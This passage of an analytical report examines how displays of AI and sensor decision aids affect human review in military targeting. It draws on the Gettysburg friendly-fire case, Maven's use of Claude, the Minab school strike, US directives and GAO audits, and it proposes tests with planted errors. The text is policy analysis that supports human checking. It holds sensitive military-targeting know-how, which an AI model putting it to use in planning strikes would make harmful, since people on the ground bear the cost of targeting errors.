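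A display would not have solved every problem. The investigators said that the captain's decision was wrong on the information available to him, and the crew ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. In the statement Janes quotes, the Navy blamed a lack of joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and poor cohesion across the carrier group. The ship had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days. But the Navy also found that the IFF software problem affected other ships, and it told reporters it had spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis. Better teamwork would have helped the crew question the label, but they still would not have known that the IFF system was down.

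### Maven and the Minab school

Air defence operators have to judge an approaching object within minutes. The Maven Smart System presents a different problem, because it can propose more targets than people can examine carefully. Katrina Manson told GZERO Media that more than 179 data feeds now enter the system. She said it could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models, such as Anthropic's Claude, and 5,000 a day afterwards. These figures describe the system's capacity, not how many targets people approved or struck in Iran.

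*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a program in which planners click, drag and drop to prepare a strike. Published accounts like this one say little about whether the screen shows a confidence figure, or the date and source of the evidence, beside a suggested target. It may well show them, though Manson's account of the targeter who clicked "accept, accept, accept" suggests that it gives few reasons.

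The deadliest known targeting error of the war may not have involved an AI suggestion. A US missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, killing more than 150 people. Albergotti's sources, most of them unnamed, blame target data that people had compiled and failed to update. The school stood in a Revolutionary Guard compound that had probably been on a US target list for years. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and an internet search would have found the school.

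Others do not accept that this settles the matter. More than 120 Democratic members of Congress wrote to the defence secretary to ask how far the military had used AI in the strikes. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, cites reports that the military used Claude through Maven during the war. These reports do not show that Claude or Maven chose the school. But even if the database was at fault, AI could have contributed indirectly if faster planning left reviewers less time to check each entry.

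Albergotti writes that AI would have been unlikely to make the same error because it can search far more information than people can. This is plausible if the software is set to compare old and new images of every target. But former officials say reviewers would normally have requested such a comparison only after noticing something odd, and it is unclear whether anyone did. If the software made comparisons only on request, it would miss errors in targets that reviewers had no doubts about.

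As with the outdated headquarters in the earlier example, the date someone last checked who was using the site would have been more useful than a confidence percentage for the image. But if most entries on a list are years old, reviewers will learn to ignore the dates. A message such as "new wall and entrance since the last review" would be rarer and harder to dismiss.

### Does tempo defeat any display?

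Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 warned that human approval might not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Manson argues that the speed of the process is quietly reducing people's ability to cross-check targets. A warning that a target is doubtful does not help a reviewer who has no time to investigate, however well designers present it.

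The military maintains that commanders always make the final call. President Trump told Time magazine in April that a human would always make lethal decisions, as Good Morning America (2026) reported. These statements address the fear of a machine that fires by itself but not the critics' point, since the targeter who kept clicking "accept" was also a human making decisions.

A better reply is that AI can give people more time. Maven condenses hours or days of planning into minutes, and commanders could spend some of the time saved on checking. Planners of strikes on fixed sites also have more time than an air-defence crew. Albergotti's sources describe human reviews in the 24 to 48 hours before such a strike. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first directed Project Maven, sees finding the right balance between people and machines as a matter for training, but also warns of "short-circuiting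 critical human review".

Some arithmetic shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose that a careful review of one target takes ten minutes:

| Targets a day | Method | Reviewers needed, on eight-hour shifts |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Ten minutes each | 21 |
| 5,000 | Ten minutes each | 104 |
| 5,000 | Ten minutes for the 500 most doubtful, one minute for the rest | 20 |

If the number of targets rose from 1,000 to 5,000 a day and the staff stayed at 21, each target would get about two minutes. An uncertainty display could pick out the 500 doubtful cases, so that reviewers spend a minute on each of the other 4,500 and the remaining time on those 500. This allows the same staff to handle five times as many targets, which is a benefit if the display picks the right ones. But if 2% of the other 4,500 are wrong, reviewers will give 90 wrong targets a day only a minute's attention each. The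 display could even make matters worse if commanders take it as a reason to raise the tempo.

A fast pace makes a display useless only when operators have no time to act on it. The enemy sets the pace when a missile is approaching a ship, but when the target is a building that has stood in the same place for years, the attacker usually sets the pace and can slow down. A limit on how many targets each person reviews per hour would preserve the time reviewers need to use the display, and commanders would have to enforce it.

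### What the rules ask of an interface

The main US policy on autonomy in weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. In April, the Congressional Research Service (2026) described the directive as requiring systems to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This requirement does not mean that operators must control systems manually. The directive's 2023 text also calls for an interface that trained operators can readily understand, with transparent feedback on system status and clear procedures for activating and deactivating functions.

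Feedback on status is close to what the Gettysburg's crew lacked. But the directive does not limit how long an operator may take to understand the display or how many wrong identifications the operator may accept, and it does not require calibrated confidence. Its definitions concern weapons that select or engage targets, so they apply less clearly to planning software that proposes targets to a staff. Americans for Responsible Innovation considers the spread of modern AI into this wider range of military uses more urgent than full autonomy.

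Rules for the physical design of displays are more detailed. The US military's human-engineering standard, MIL-STD-1472, includes rules on legibility, labels and alarms. These rules are necessary, but a display could meet them and still show a badly miscalibrated confidence percentage.

International texts are even more general. Drafts from the UN expert group on autonomous weapons have called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which leaves each state to decide what that means for an operator's screen. Puscas's report for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, is easier to turn into a test, because if monitoring and overriding are an operator's two means of control, testers can measure whether the operator notices an error and whether they can then stop the system in time.

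The Pentagon has been slow to put the existing US rules into practice. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a review of the Pentagon's responsible-AI work. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), the GAO surveyed officials from ten of more than 300 projects. Six had identified risks in using their systems in operations. Four said their requirements did not align with the Pentagon's six responsible-AI principles, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. The principles come from a 2021 memo and are not binding.

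Ten projects are too few to describe the other 290. Even if the GAO had chosen them at random, three out of ten would be consistent with anywhere from 7% to 65% of all projects. Some were also at an early stage. But monitoring after deployment matters a great deal for displayed confidence, because if nobody compares the aid's percentages with what the objects turned out to be, the display will keep showing them after a change in conditions has made them wrong.

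Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that the office responsible for this work had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, and that 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's responsible-AI plan were unfinished in April. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that good testing helps operators understand a system's strengths and limitations.

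An earlier GAO review, described in *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025), found that the Pentagon's testing policies did not fully follow leading practices, such as involving testers early and collecting users' feedback repeatedly. The defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires a standard framework for assessing the AI models the department uses, according to the Institute for Law & AI. A framework that assessed only the model would miss errors that arise from the interaction between the model and its user.

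### How to test "understandable to trained operators"

A buyer could turn that phrase into a test by giving trained crews an aid that makes planted errors and measuring what they do. Half of the crews would use the proposed display and the others a plain one, with the same aid and the same errors. The accidents suggest some of the cases:

| Planted problem | What the crew should do | Time limit |
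|---|---|---|
| The transponder system fails, and a friendly aircraft appears as "unknown" | Stop treating the missing reply as evidence | A few minutes, starting just after a shift change |
| A military code from elsewhere attaches itself to a climbing airliner | Notice that the code does not match the track | Under four minutes, during another engagement |
| A friendly jet fits a broad missile profile | Look for other evidence, or hold fire if the rules allow | One minute |
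| A target entry is correct about the building but out of date about its use | Send it back for a new check | The average time per target in a real operation |
| An unfamiliar object gets a confident wrong label | Reject the label in spite of the high confidence | The same as for ordinary objects |

The last case matters because crews who learn to trust a display's warnings can do well in the other cases and then be misled when no warning appears. The test also needs correct recommendations that look doubtful, or a crew could pass by rejecting every recommendation.

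After the Vincennes accident, Fogarty similarly suggested that some of the target drones in live missile exercises could fly like airliners, with the right transponder codes, close to simulated enemies. Crist recommended that the Navy consider measuring how stress affects crews in battle simulations. Such exercises would test the crew, the aid and the display together, though they would cost far more than a laboratory study.

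The scoring has to allow for how rare errors are in the field. Suppose that crews with the plain display reject 60% of wrong advice and accept 90% of right advice, while crews with the new display reject 75% and accept 75%. If the aid is right 95% of the time, then in every 1,000 recommendations the new display prevents between seven and eight wrong acceptances but causes about 142 more rejections of right advice, or 19 for each extra error caught. That might be acceptable for a strike that can wait, since a rejection may only mean another look, but it would probably be disastrous for missile defence. Before the test, commanders should decide for each use how many extra rejections of right advice they will accept for each extra error caught.

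Testing also takes longer when errors are rare. To show with 95% confidence that crews miss fewer than one planted error in ten, testers need crews to catch 29 in a row. If the aid is wrong once in 100 recommendations, 29 errors will take about 2,900 recommendations. Testers can shorten this by planting more errors, but crews who meet an error every few minutes will expect the next one and check more than they would on duty. A good compromise is to run most of the test with frequent errors, then give each of at least 29 crews a long, quiet session with one error near the end. Using separate crews also prevents a few very alert people from determining the result.

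Tests of workload should combine the ratings with a second task that matters, such as handling surface contacts while an unknown aircraft approaches. The buyer would also have to decide in advance how far performance on that task may decline.

### What accident records leave out

Accident files record almost only failures, whereas tests can also count successes. If a fault warning stops nine crews out of ten from firing at friendly forces, only the tenth crew is investigated. A useless warning and a very good one would therefore look alike in the files, because both were on the screen when a crew fired. Near misses also tend to go unrecorded. The public knows about the near miss involving a second F/A-18 near the Gettysburg largely because the ship had just shot down the first.

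To estimate a rate, investigators also need to know how many similar encounters ended harmlessly. One exhibit from the Vincennes inquiry analyses a month of challenges and warnings issued to aircraft in the Gulf before the shooting. Routine records of this kind could show how often crews suspected that an airliner was a fighter and what changed their minds.

People's memories are a poor substitute for recordings. One member of the Vincennes's crew remembered the airliner at 7,800 feet and six miles away when the missile hit, but Fogarty found that this was its altitude 33 seconds later, as it fell towards the sea. Recordings have gaps too. Aegis saved what most of the operators did at their consoles, but investigators could not extract the data from the displays of the captain and his closest advisers. They could establish what data the ship had on Flight 655, but not what the captain had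 called up on his own screen before he fired.
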